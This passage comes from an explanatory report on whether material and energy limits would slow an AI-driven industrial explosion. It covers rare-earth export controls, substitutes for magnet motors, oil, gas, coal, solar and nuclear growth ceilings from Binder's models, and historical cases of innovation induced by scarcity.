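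Buyers mostly responded by seeking licences and other suppliers. Carmakers usually test a new motor for years before they sell it, so they could not restart a production line within a few weeks by redesigning the motor. BMW and Renault had an advantage because they already sold electric cars with magnet-free drive motors.

New refining capacity has taken longer to build. Johnston counts at least five American companies that were developing commercial plants to process dysprosium, terbium and similar metals in 2025, but none produced commercial quantities steadily that year. In August the American government lent the Mountain Pass mine in California $150 million for a separation plant, and in November it approved a $465 million loan for a Brazilian mine. An Australian company announced another plant in Malaysia. Total American production of rare-earth compounds and metals roughly doubled in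 2025, to 8,900 tonnes. But BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, describes refining capacity outside China as still relatively small. It also reports that worldwide investment in critical minerals fell by 9 per cent in 2025.

The response was slower still for germanium. Project Blue's *USA bolsters downstream germanium refining capabilities for military applications* (2026) describes an $18.1 million American investment announced in January 2026, about two and a half years after China's first restrictions. By then, China's reported exports of germanium metal had fallen about 80 per cent, from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025.

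Other countries have also restricted exports. Congo, which mines almost three-quarters of the world's cobalt, banned cobalt exports in February 2025 to raise prices. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, about 42 per cent of what it mined in 2025. Industrial Info's *IEA Global Critical Minerals Risks Became Realities in 2025* reports that Zimbabwe has restricted trade in lithium and Mozambique in graphite.

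How much these controls would slow an industrial explosion depends on where it happened. Chinese factories would have most of the world's refineries nearby, while the United States might have to build its own first. AI could speed up construction but would not make a rival government more willing to sell. A country whose rival was doubling its industry every year would have an unusually strong reason to withhold these metals.

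### Motors without rare earths

Companies could use less dysprosium and still make strong magnets. Many magnet makers already add it only near the edges of the tiny crystals inside a magnet, where it helps most, and a motor that stays cool may need none. Other options replace rare earths completely, but how new they are depends on where the motor will be used.

| Substitute | In factory machines and vehicles | In robot joints | Main penalty |
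|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets with little or no dysprosium | Known substitute | Known substitute | Weaken sooner in heat |
| Ferrite magnets | Known substitute | Scale-up | About a third as strong |
| Motors without magnets | Known substitute | Scale-up for large joints, invention for fingers | Larger, heavier and often less efficient |
| Iron-nitride magnets | Scale-up | Scale-up | Unproven in volume |

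Ferrite magnets contain iron oxide with strontium or barium, all of which are much easier to obtain than neodymium. Manufacturers use them in loudspeakers and small car motors. Induction motors, which create their magnetic field with electric current rather than permanent magnets, already drive most factory pumps, fans and conveyors. Using them more widely would need more copper or aluminium, but no new design.

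Magnet-free motors are harder to use in robot joints because the robot has to carry them. Suppose a 60-kilogram humanoid contains 15 kilograms of motors, and magnet-free ones weigh twice as much. The robot then weighs 75 kilograms, and its legs need stronger motors to carry the extra weight. Fingers are harder still because their motors must be small. A permanent magnet keeps its strength when it shrinks, but a smaller coil has thinner wires that carry less current, so it produces a weaker field. Nobody has shown that a humanlike hand with magnet-free electric motors can do industrial work.

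Engineers could avoid electric motors in the joints by using oil under pressure. Unimate, the first industrial robot, used hydraulics to lift hot metal parts at a General Motors plant in 1961, and excavators still use them. One large pump can drive many joints, and the pump's motor doesn't need magnets. Grippers can run on compressed air, as many in factories already do. A hydraulic arm bolted to the floor is therefore a known substitute, though it can leak and usually wastes more energy than an electric one. Boston Dynamics built a hydraulic humanoid, Atlas, that could run and do backflips. But it never sold that version and replaced it with an electric one in 2024, so putting a hydraulic humanoid into factories would still require scale-up.

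## Whether existing power sources can supply ten or a hundred times more energy

Mines, smelters and robots all need energy, so industry could keep multiplying only if its power supply did too. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules for the first time in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts, which Binder rounds to 18 TW.

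Fossil fuels supplied 86 per cent of this energy, but burning them wastes about two-thirds of their energy, as Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* explains. Electric motors waste much less. If one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel, as Binder assumes, today's economy could run on about 8 TW of electricity. An economy ten times larger would need about 80 TW, and one a hundred times larger would need about 800 TW.

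Energy use has risen sixfold since the early 1950s, while the world economy has grown fourteenfold (Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*). Much of that difference came from better machines and a shift towards services. But copies of existing machines would use as much energy as the originals, and a fast-growing economy would make more steel and provide fewer services. It is safer to assume that ten times the output would take ten times the energy.

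### Why Binder gives three limits for oil

To estimate how much industrial expansion oil could support, Binder separates the oil used to build things from the oil people burned in daily use. Companies have extracted about 1,572 billion barrels so far, and he estimates that they could still recover about 1,500 billion. He attributes roughly 500 billion of the barrels already used to building today's factories, roads and other capital. Building a second copy of that capital would take another 500 billion, plus 200 to 500 billion for transport, chemicals and heat during construction.

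Binder's texts give different limits. The main text of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the limit at four times the economy's present size, and an appendix puts it at about two times. In his August 2026 essay, Binder writes that cheap oil would be gone once the economy had grown "severalfold".

Most of the spread follows from his own numbers. If all 1,500 billion barrels of remaining oil went into building capital, they would supply three more copies, quadrupling the economy. If some went to other uses, they would supply only one and a half to two, for an economy 2.5 to 3 times its present size. The appendix covers only twofold, fivefold and tenfold economies, and the remaining oil could build only the twofold one. The definition of "cheap" also matters, because oil from onshore Middle Eastern fields breaks even at about $27 a barrel, compared with $65 for oil sands and $90 for Arctic oil.

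The rate of oil production is probably a tighter limit than the size of the reserves. The world now produces about 100 million barrels a day, or 37 billion a year, and Binder expects costs to rise steeply above 110 million a day. If the economy duplicated all its capital in 4.3 years, as in his transition estimate, it would use roughly 160 to 230 billion barrels a year, four to six times present output. A real expansion would need less, since duplicating houses and shops could wait.

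Needing more equipment to produce oil and gas would slow growth much more than needing more to produce metal. If oil and gas companies needed five times as much equipment for the same output, Binder's central growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year. If they needed twenty times as much, it would fall to 0.23, a doubling time of three years.

### Gas, coal and the climate

The table applies the same method to the other fuels. The last column is the economy's maximum size, as a multiple of today's, if it still depended on that fuel for the same uses as now.

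| Fuel | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Used to build today's capital | Maximum size of economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 1,572 billion barrels | 1,500 billion barrels | 500 billion barrels | 2.5 to 4 times |
| Natural gas | 150 trillion m³ | 790 trillion m³ | 38 trillion m³ | 8 to 10 times |
| Coal | 400 billion tonnes | Over 9,600 billion tonnes | 130 billion tonnes | Perhaps 75 times |

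Gas lasts longer than oil because people have used only about a sixth of it. Binder writes in another appendix that neither oil nor gas could support much more than a doubling, but this contradicts his figures for gas and may be a mistake.

Coal could support tenfold growth but not hundredfold growth, although Binder considers it sufficient for an economy of any plausible size. Just building 99 more copies of the economy would take almost 13,000 billion tonnes. The table's figure of 75 is also generous, because it ignores coal burned for other purposes. Deeper mines would cost more, but coal mining is such a small industry that even a twentyfold increase in its equipment would lower growth only from 0.79 to 0.71. Coal is also a known substitute for oil. The South African company Sasol has made liquid fuel from it since 1955, though the process wastes much of the coal's energy.

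The atmosphere is a tighter limit than the amount of coal and gas in the ground. Binder's tenfold economy would burn about 675 trillion cubic metres of gas, and building its capital would take about 1.17 trillion tonnes of coal. Together they would release about 3.6 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than people have emitted since 1850. At the usual estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, that would add about 1.6°C of warming, and other uses of coal would add more. Power stations could capture some of the carbon dioxide, but very few do now.

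### What electrification does to the growth rate

An economy that stopped burning fuel could use solar panels, wind turbines or nuclear plants, all known designs. In the first part of his series, Binder replaces the whole power supply with one of these at a time and recalculates the growth rate. The rates in the table assume plants that run day and night, and leave out construction lags.

| Power supply | Growth per year, 2023 costs | Growth per year, projected 2030 costs | Doubling time, 2023 costs |
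|---|---|---|---|
| Present mix, mostly fossil | 0.79 | – | 11 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 14 months |
| Wind without storage | 0.57 | 0.65 | 15 months |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 22 months |

The projected costs for 2030 include improvements that companies hadn't yet made in 2023, so the 2023 figures are the better guide to growth by copying. They also fit the statement in Binder's essay that, at today's costs, an electrified economy would double in closer to two years than one.

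The solar figures are still optimistic. A battery that can meet full demand for only four hours won't last the night, and Binder notes that a real grid would also need transmission and backup that he hasn't modelled. A mixture of sources would need less storage than solar alone, but he considers wind and hydroelectric power too limited to supply a much larger economy, which leaves nuclear and solar.

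### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants run at night, but they take a long time to build. Japan completed a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in four years in the 1990s, while the first new reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took more than ten. If each plant takes five years and nuclear capacity grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, builders would need about 11 times as much capacity under construction as in operation. Money spent on a plant would earn nothing for an average of two and a half years, and in that time it could have grown 3.5-fold elsewhere in the economy. The plant would therefore cost the economy about 3.5 times its price. Binder's nuclear growth rate doesn't include the effect of this delay, so the real rate would be lower.

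Reactor builders would also have to start from a small base. Construction began on just over 12 gigawatts of reactors in 2025 (Razzouk, 2026, *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*). Those reactors would supply less than 0.2 per cent of the 8 terawatts that today's economy would need if it ran entirely on electricity.

Uranium supply is another problem for copying existing reactor designs. The world's reactors produce about 0.3 TW of electricity and use about 67,000 tonnes of uranium a year, while known resources are about 8 million tonnes. Conventional reactors would use all of that in four or five years if they supplied 8 TW, and in less than six months if they supplied 80 TW.

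Breeder reactors could extract perhaps 60 times as much energy from each tonne of uranium as ordinary reactors do. Russia has run large breeders for decades, but very few exist. A breeder typically takes ten years or more to make enough surplus fuel to start another, so breeders could not multiply quickly on their own fuel. Seawater contains far more uranium than known deposits, but nobody extracts it commercially. Supplying ten times today's energy use with nuclear power would therefore depend on scaling up breeders or seawater extraction, even though ordinary reactors are a mature design.

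### Energy payback time

Solar panels are limited instead by the energy needed to make them. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If making a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) and the panel produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

Payback time limits growth even if nothing else is scarce. Suppose panels have a payback time of ten days and all their energy goes into making more panels. Each one then supplies a tenth of the energy for a new panel each day, so the number of panels can't grow by more than a tenth a day. In general, for a payback time T, the growth rate can't exceed 1/T, and the doubling time can't be shorter than 0.693 × T, which is about a week for these panels.

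In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculates payback times from the 2017 input-output tables. He compares today's economy with one that uses electricity instead of fossil fuels and gets all of it from large solar farms. He assumes both are fully automated, run day and night, and have no facilities for human workers.

| | Today's energy sources | All-solar economy |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time of the electricity sector | 0.08 years | 1.57 years |
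| Growth limit from that sector alone, per year | 12.3 | 0.64 |
| Maximum growth of the whole economy, per year | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

The difference between the two payback times is smaller than it looks. Much of the energy needed to build a power station now comes directly from coal, oil and gas, so it doesn't count as output of the electricity sector. In the all-solar economy, electricity has to supply that energy too. But solar power also needs more equipment, because nights and clouds limit panels' average output over a year to about a fifth of their maximum.

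Published life-cycle studies, which add up the energy needed for each part of a solar farm, generally give a payback time of about a year. That would allow growth of up to 1.0 a year, or a doubling time of about eight months. Binder's longer figure also counts the wear on suppliers' equipment. Many of the studies also get a shorter payback time by crediting solar electricity with all the fuel that a conventional power station would have burned to produce it. An economy without such power stations would have no fuel to save, so Binder prefers to count only the electricity. His estimate seems reasonable for an economy that runs entirely on solar power.

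His two estimates of the slowdown are harder to reconcile. In the first part of the series, switching to solar power without batteries lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.61, but in the fourth part the same switch more than halves growth. Both estimates still imply that an all-solar economy would double in one to two years.

Binder finds that even if energy cost nothing, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which means doubling every five and a half months. Machine tools, steel and other equipment would then limit growth.

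### How fast solar, batteries and grids are growing

Companies and households installed 605 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025, 61 per cent of them in China (pv magazine's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026)). The 605 gigawatts is the panels' full output in bright sun. Solar generation rose by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025, which averages about 70 gigawatts over the year (Mining Weekly's *Global energy demand up 1.3% in 2025, electricity demand up by 3%* (2026)).

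Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that solar energy grew by 30 per cent that year, which implies a total of around 2,600 terawatt-hours, or an average of 0.3 TW. Supplying 8 TW would take almost five doublings, and supplying 80 TW about eight.

Solar capacity has doubled roughly every three years since 2000, according to Climate Now's *Episode 70*. At that pace, eight doublings would take 24 years, compared with a little over 11 at Binder's 17-month doubling time. But yearly installations grew by only 12 per cent in 2025, a rate that would double them in about six years. Manufacturers could already make far more panels than they sold, so a lack of factories was not what limited growth.

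Storage would have to grow more. Companies added about 110 gigawatts of batteries to power grids in 2025, and Razzouk describes storage as the fastest-growing technology in the power sector. Storing 12 hours of electricity for an 8 TW economy would take about 100 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, more than 60 times what the world now buys each year for all uses, including cars. Some factories could run only in daylight, but the economy would then need more factories to produce the same output. Aluminium smelters can't stop every night, because the molten metal would solidify.

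Connecting new power plants can take longer than building them. In the United States, high-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years or more, and large transformers take two to four years to arrive, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. Part of the delay for lines is paperwork. China built a line more than 3,000 kilometres long in about three years, so known designs allow much faster construction where the government approves the route. More factories would shorten the wait for transformers.

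World electricity demand grew by 3 per cent in 2025, a rate that would double it in 23 years. Low-emission generation rose by more than the total increase in generation, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), so most growth already comes from designs that burn no fuel. But doubling supply in four years, as in Binder's transition estimate, would require growth of 19 per cent a year, about six times the 2025 rate.

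### Solar power at 100 and 1,000 terawatts

Sunlight is plentiful, but today's panels would need a lot of land and metal. The table gives rough estimates for solar farms that supply an average of 100 TW and 1,000 TW, a little more than economies ten and a hundred times today's size would need. The estimates assume current designs with 12 hours of storage in lithium batteries.

| Requirement | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | Amount available |
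|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 8 million km² | 83 million km² | 149 million km² of land on Earth |
| Copper | 1.4 billion tonnes | 14 billion tonnes | 5–6 billion tonnes in all usable deposits |
| Silver | 5 million tonnes | 50 million tonnes | 0.64 million tonnes of reserves |
| Lithium | 180 million tonnes | 1,800 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes of known resources |

At 100 TW, the solar farms would cover almost as much land as the Sahara. Of the three metals, copper and silver have known substitutes. Aluminium can replace most of the copper cable, and the Chinese company Aiko already sells panels without silver. Lithium is harder to replace on this scale because companies are still expanding production of sodium-ion batteries. Nuclear or wind power at night would reduce the need for storage.

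Generating 1,000 TW from solar farms with today's spacing would take more than half of the world's land. American solar farms average about 12 watts per square metre, partly because owners leave gaps between rows so that panels don't shade each other. Panels laid flat and edge to edge in sunny places could deliver about 40 watts per square metre, and would need 25 million square kilometres, about the area of North America. That might be physically possible, but it would leave little room for anything else in the sunniest regions, and lithium batteries could not provide the storage.

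### When waste heat matters

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly a hundredth of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

The heat would matter much more in a hundredfold economy, especially with nuclear power. For each unit of electricity, a nuclear plant releases about two more units of heat. A tenfold economy with 80 TW of nuclear electricity would produce 240 TW of heat, which would eventually warm the planet by about 0.4°C. A hundredfold economy with 800 TW would eventually warm it by between 3°C and 4°C, a larger effect than that of doubling carbon dioxide. Breeder and fusion reactors would have much the same problem, since they also make electricity from heat.

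Solar power adds less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. But panels are darker than desert sand, so covering enough bright desert to supply 800 TW could have up to half the warming effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Waste heat is therefore a minor problem at ten times today's output and a serious one at a hundred times, whichever of these sources the economy uses.

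### Binder's ten-day power system

In the same fourth part, Binder stops assuming present production methods and asks how quickly a solar power system could generate as much energy as it took to build if engineers optimized it only for that speed. Most of the weight of today's panels helps them survive outdoors for 25 years. A fast-growing economy would benefit little from the later years, so Binder designs every part to last only one year.

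His panel is a sheet of plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Machines would roll it out on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskites, crystals that absorb light so well that each layer can be a hundred times thinner than a human hair. Together they form a tandem cell, in which the top layer captures visible light and the bottom one captures infrared.

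A square metre of this film would take 4.1 MJ to make and would deliver an average of 40 watts, or about 3.5 MJ a day. The panel would therefore repay its energy in little more than a day. The rest of the system takes longer:

| System | Energy payback time |
|---|---|
| Panels with cables and converters, power used on site | 1.7 days |
| The same, with batteries for the night | 4.3 days |
| With batteries and a 1,000 km power line | 10.4 days |
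| With batteries and a 3,000 km power line | 28.4 days |

The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They waste almost half of the electricity, but their main ingredient costs almost nothing.

Binder then adds the energy needed to build the factories that make the system, and the time to start them up. With a 1,000-kilometre line and batteries, the system could double every 16 days. Slow deliveries between factories would lengthen that to about a month at most, and factories as capital-intensive as today's would have a similar effect.

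Much of this system exists only in laboratories or on paper. Researchers have made perovskite tandem cells with an efficiency of 28 per cent, and Binder assumes 22 to 25 per cent for a full panel. A few companies have begun to sell perovskite panels, but none sells a tandem film that can lie on the ground for a year. Nobody knows how well such a film would survive wind, hail and dust. Researchers have tested the preferred battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but Binder estimates that a simpler one would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55 to 50 per cent.

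The construction times are even less certain. Binder used the AI model Claude to help design the system and to estimate how long each type of plant would take to build. Most of its estimates were two to three weeks, compared with 168 days for Tesla's Shanghai factory.

Materials could also run short. The table lists the elements for which this design would need nearly all of the reserves or more, with amounts in millions of tonnes.

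| Element | Needed at 100 TW | Needed at 1,000 TW | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.19 or less |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 |

Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and using caesium-free perovskites, though companies do neither on anything like this scale. He expects copper to run short only once panels cover most of the land. But at 1,000 TW, the power system alone would use 90 per cent of current copper reserves, and the rest of the economy would need copper too. Still, today's solar farms would need about 16 times as much copper as this design for the same output.

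The film's short life would matter more once growth slowed. Keeping 100 TW running would take about 250 million tonnes of new film a year, more than half of the world's current plastic production.

Binder makes a good case that physics allows a solar system to generate, in weeks or less, as much energy as was used to build it, but that speed comes from scaling up a new design. Lighter versions of ordinary silicon panels, with thinner glass and no frame, might achieve some of the speedup, although manufacturers would have to find out how long they lasted. In Binder's model, the wider economy would still take five and a half months to double if energy were free and everything else stayed as it is now, and he thinks robots, vehicles and chips may be harder to speed up than power.

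### The cost of using only existing designs

The economy could use its present mix of fuels for the first doubling, and perhaps part of the second, while it built solar farms and grids. Growth would slow as oil became scarce. Beyond about three times today's size, the economy would have to rely on coal and gas and accept the warming, or switch mostly to electricity.

Solar power could raise energy supply to roughly ten times today's level with panels and cables that companies already sell, but providing power at night would take almost all known lithium for batteries or a good deal of power from other sources. At Binder's growth rates of 0.37 to 0.48 a year, tenfold growth would take about five to six years, compared with three years on today's fuels if they lasted. Construction lags and the slow first doubling would lengthen both times.

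Existing designs could not power an economy a hundred times larger. Coal would run out, ordinary reactors would use up their uranium within weeks, and solar power would need a different kind of storage and much tighter spacing. But at these growth rates such an economy would be at least nine years away, giving engineers time to try to scale up sodium batteries, breeder reactors or Binder's film.

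## How quickly scarcity has produced new technology

Once an economy lacks the copper, lithium or oil to keep growing with its existing designs, it can grow only as fast as new designs replace them. High prices for these materials would give companies a reason to look for replacements. Economists have measured how strongly inventors respond to high prices, and past shortages give some idea of how long a replacement takes.

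### From Hicks to directed technical change

Induced innovation is invention aimed at using less of an input because it has become scarce or expensive. The economist John Hicks proposed the idea in 1932, calling a change in relative prices "itself a spur to invention".

Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, explains why economists took decades to turn this idea into a satisfactory model. In the models of the 1960s, each firm chose between inventions that save labour and inventions that save another input, and more of one meant less of the other. The models assumed that firms tried to cut costs as fast as possible at each moment, rather than maximise profits over time. If firms did maximise profits, competition between them would have no stable outcome. Doubling inputs and improving technology together more than doubles output, so a firm that controlled both would always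 gain by growing. Later models avoid this problem by leaving invention to separate companies, which patent new machines and sell them at a profit.

In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), Acemoglu uses this approach to work out which inputs inventors will concentrate on. Goods made from a scarce input sell for more, which raises the value of machines that use that input well. This price effect draws inventors toward scarce inputs, while the market size effect draws them toward plentiful ones, because they can sell more machines when there is more of the input to use them on.

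The stronger force depends on how easily buyers can switch between inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the relative amounts people use when relative prices change by 1 per cent. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the supplies of two inputs. With existing technology held constant, the reward for inventing a machine for the first input, relative to one for the second, is proportional to

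(Z₁/Z₂)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose the supply of the first input halves. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the relative reward doubles and inventors try to get more out of the scarce input. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the reward falls by 29 per cent and inventors work on the plentiful input instead. A shortage of dysprosium, which has few good substitutes in magnets that run hot, should therefore lead to magnets that need less of it. A shortage of copper for wiring should lead to better equipment that uses aluminium, which would also ease the shortage.

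However, this model predicts what inventors will work on but doesn't predict whether they will invent more in total. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, finds that a shortage of workers speeds up technological progress only if the new technology lowers the value of an extra worker, as a machine that replaces workers does. If the technology makes an extra worker more valuable, a shortage slows progress, because there are fewer workers to use it. The historian H. J. Habakkuk claimed that scarce labour made nineteenth-century American industry more inventive than British industry. On Acemoglu's analysis, that could be true of machines that replaced workers but not of technology in general.

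The same mathematics applies to other inputs. A copper shortage would encourage people to invent motors that don't use copper and discourage them from improving motors that do. Scarcity could therefore bring a replacement sooner without making the economy as a whole more inventive.

### Energy prices and patents

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how invention responded to the oil shocks of the 1970s. He calculated what share of each year's successful patent applications by Americans was for each of 11 energy technologies. Using shares removes changes that affect all patents equally, such as a new patent law. He then estimated how the shares responded to current and past energy prices, allowing for how much useful knowledge inventors already had, which he judged from how often later patents cited earlier ones.

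Popp (2003) later summarised the results in *Lessons From Patents*, reporting that a 10 per cent rise in energy prices eventually increases energy patenting by about 3.5 per cent. By the same formula, doubling the price would increase patenting by 28 per cent, and a tenfold rise would slightly more than double it, though average energy prices never rose nearly that much in his data. Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied 18 rich countries over 30 years and found almost the same response. A 10 per cent rise in energy prices over the previous five years led to 3.4 per cent more environmental inventions.

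The response was also fast. Americans applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. The oil embargo began only in October 1973, so some of the first year's increase probably had other causes. In Popp's model, each year's price has 0.829 times as much influence as the following year's, so a fraction 1 − 0.829ⁿ of the full response arrives within n years. That is half in under four years, 61 per cent in five and 85 per cent in ten. (He gives 3.71 years as the mean delay and 4.86 as the median, but his formula implies the reverse.)

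Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the early peak to diminishing returns. Later inventors cited newer energy patents less often, which suggests that each round of inventions left less for the next round to build on. If he is right, invention would slow after the first few years of a long shortage.

In a separate calculation, Popp estimated how 13 energy-intensive industries reduced their energy use when prices rose. He attributed about one-third of the short-run reduction to new inventions and the other two-thirds to switching between inputs with technology that already existed.

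Patents also measure research, not production. Solar panels did not supply 1 per cent of the world's electricity until about 2015, four decades after the jump in patents. Oil became cheap again in the 1980s, which removed much of the reason to buy the panels, so a lasting shortage might have shortened that delay.

### British cotton machinery in the American Civil War

Energy prices rise for many reasons, some of which could also affect inventors directly. A war that cuts off one material is a cleaner test. In 1860 Britain bought 77 per cent of its raw cotton from the United States and 17 per cent from India. After the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Northern navy blockaded Southern ports. British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked shorter hours.

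Mills turned to Indian cotton, which had shorter fibres, more dirt and seeds that were hard to remove. To examine whether inventors responded, Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 kinds of machinery for preparing and spinning cotton. Three of these dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton: gins that remove seeds, machines that open and beat the compressed fibres, and carding machines that remove dirt. The other 19 served as a comparison group.

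During the war, patents for the three kinds rose to about three times the number expected from the comparison group. Their share of all the patents Hanlon studied rose from 4–6 per cent to a peak of more than 15 per cent in 1863, then fell back to 6 per cent by 1867. With only three affected groups, chance could produce a misleading result, so he repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible combinations of three groups out of 22. Almost none showed an effect as large.

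Hanlon also found signs that mills used the new machines. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker that had sold no gins just before the war, went through four gin designs in four years. He estimates that mills wasted 22 per cent of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 15.5 to 17.9 per cent by 1866–1868. He infers these figures from total waste and the share of Indian cotton, so cleaner deliveries from India may explain part of the improvement.

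Prices support his interpretation. Indian cotton became much more plentiful relative to American cotton, which should have lowered its relative price. That price did fall until early 1862, but it then recovered to its pre-war level and stayed there until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful, but inventors mostly ignored these small suppliers, and their relative prices stayed low.

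This is strong evidence that inventors can respond to a shortage within a year or two. But these inventors were adapting familiar machines to a known substitute, not inventing a new fibre. Even with the new machines, British mills did not return to normal output until the war ended.

### Five shortages with dates

The table covers five responses to scarcity, from the first shortage or serious warning until each response provided a large share of supply. Some dates are approximate because shortages often develop gradually.

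| Response | Shortage or warning | Working process | First commercial plant | Large share of supply | Science known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ammonia | 1898 | 1909 | 1913 | About 1930, worldwide | Much of the theory, but no good catalyst |
| Froth flotation | 1890s | About 1905 | About 1905 for zinc, 1915 for copper | Mid-1920s, US copper | Very little |
| Taconite iron ore | 1910s, urgent in the 1940s | 1910s | 1922 (failed), 1955 | About 1970, US iron ore | Most of it |
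| US synthetic rubber | 1942 | 1929, in Germany | 1937 in Germany, 1942 in the US | 1944, US rubber | Nearly all |
| Rare earths from outside China | 2010 | Decades earlier | 2012–2013 | 2014, about 30 per cent of world supply | Nearly all |

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that Chile's nitrate deposits would run out, and that wheat-eating countries would go hungry unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in air. Two methods were in commercial use by about 1905, but both needed a lot of electricity. Fritz Haber demonstrated a better one in 1909, combining nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure. The German company BASF then tested thousands of catalysts and had to develop reactors that hot hydrogen would not crack. Its first plant opened in 1913, before Chile's nitrates had run out.

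Froth flotation began with zinc and lead. By the 1890s, miners at Broken Hill in Australia had dug through the easily treated ore near the surface, and the ore below contained lead and zinc minerals that existing methods could not separate well. Inventors found by trial and error that oil and air bubbles would lift the valuable minerals out, long before chemists could explain why. American copper mines adopted the method about ten years later. They were already mining low-grade ore, but their older equipment often lost about a third of the copper.

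Taconite is a hard rock that contains roughly 25 to 30 per cent iron. Engineers in Minnesota began learning to process it in the 1910s because they expected the state's rich ore to run out. A company opened a plant in 1922 but closed it two years later because rich ore was still cheap. Heavy mining during the Second World War made the problem urgent, and a successful large plant opened in 1955. Engineers used familiar mills and magnets to grind the rock and separate out an iron-rich powder, but they had to learn to form the powder into pellets strong enough for a blast furnace.

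The American rubber programme was by far the fastest. Early in 1942 Japan conquered the plantations that supplied about 90 per cent of American rubber. The US government paid for about 50 factories, and production of synthetic rubber rose from under 10,000 tonnes in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. But German chemists had developed the main type used in the programme in 1929, and a German factory was making it in 1937. By the definitions used here, it was a known substitute, although American companies had little experience of making it. German companies had been trying to make synthetic rubber since before 1910, and what they produced in the First World War was poor. Measured from the start of those efforts, synthetic rubber took about 30 years instead of two.

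### After the rare-earth shock of 2010

China cut its export quotas for rare earths sharply in 2010, and shipments to Japan stopped for a time that autumn during a dispute over islands. Prices peaked in 2011. Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, a newsletter from a free-market think tank, reports that prices soon returned to their earlier level and that China's share of the market fell from more than 90 per cent to about 70 per cent by 2014.

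Most of the relief came from known designs. Companies opened or reopened mines in Australia and California, oil refineries temporarily used other catalysts, and magnet makers changed their alloys to need less rare earth. Smugglers also moved an estimated 15 to 30 per cent of Chinese production out of the country. In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, Gholz likewise credits new supply, market adjustments and China's difficulty enforcing its own rules.

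Inventions related to rare earths also surged worldwide, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). Industries that relied more on these metals had larger increases in both these inventions and exports. In the paper's model, new technology makes up for the economic losses from the restrictions. That result depends on the model as well as on the patents, and it doesn't show that inventions caused prices to fall as early as 2011. One useful invention didn't reach the market until 2016, when Honda began selling a hybrid car whose motor magnets contained no dysprosium or terbium.

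Gizmodo's *How China's Rare Earth Weapon Went From Boom to Bust* cites a US government warning that rebuilding an American supply chain might take up to 15 years, but four years after the 2010 shock it called China's weapon a dud. The low prices that ended the crisis also helped to bankrupt the Californian mine's owner in 2015. The companies had got through the first shortage without replacing most of what they depended on, and when China tightened its controls again in 2025, car factories soon ran short of magnets.

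### From wood to coal

A replacement can also be better than the input it replaces. Before 1600, the British economy depended on land for food, animal power and most of its fuel. Coal needs very little land. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that replacing England's coal with firewood would have taken about 11 million acres of woodland in 1800 and 48 million in 1850, more than the area of England and Wales.

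Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated British growth over several centuries and found that wages rose more in the 60 years after 1800 than in the 200 years before. Population and capital were also growing quickly. If the economy had still depended on land as much as before, this growth should have made land much more expensive, but rents hardly rose. They conclude that the economy had become much less dependent on land, and that this explains a large part of the acceleration in growth. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2020) found that European cities near coalfields grew faster than others, but only after 1750, when people had begun to use coal in new ways.

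Gregory Clark and David Jacks (2007) give coal less credit, estimating that owning coal deposits added almost nothing to British incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Land rents could also have stayed low for other reasons, such as imported food. The British case shows that growth need not slow when an economy gives up a scarce input, but it can't show how much of the growth came from the change.

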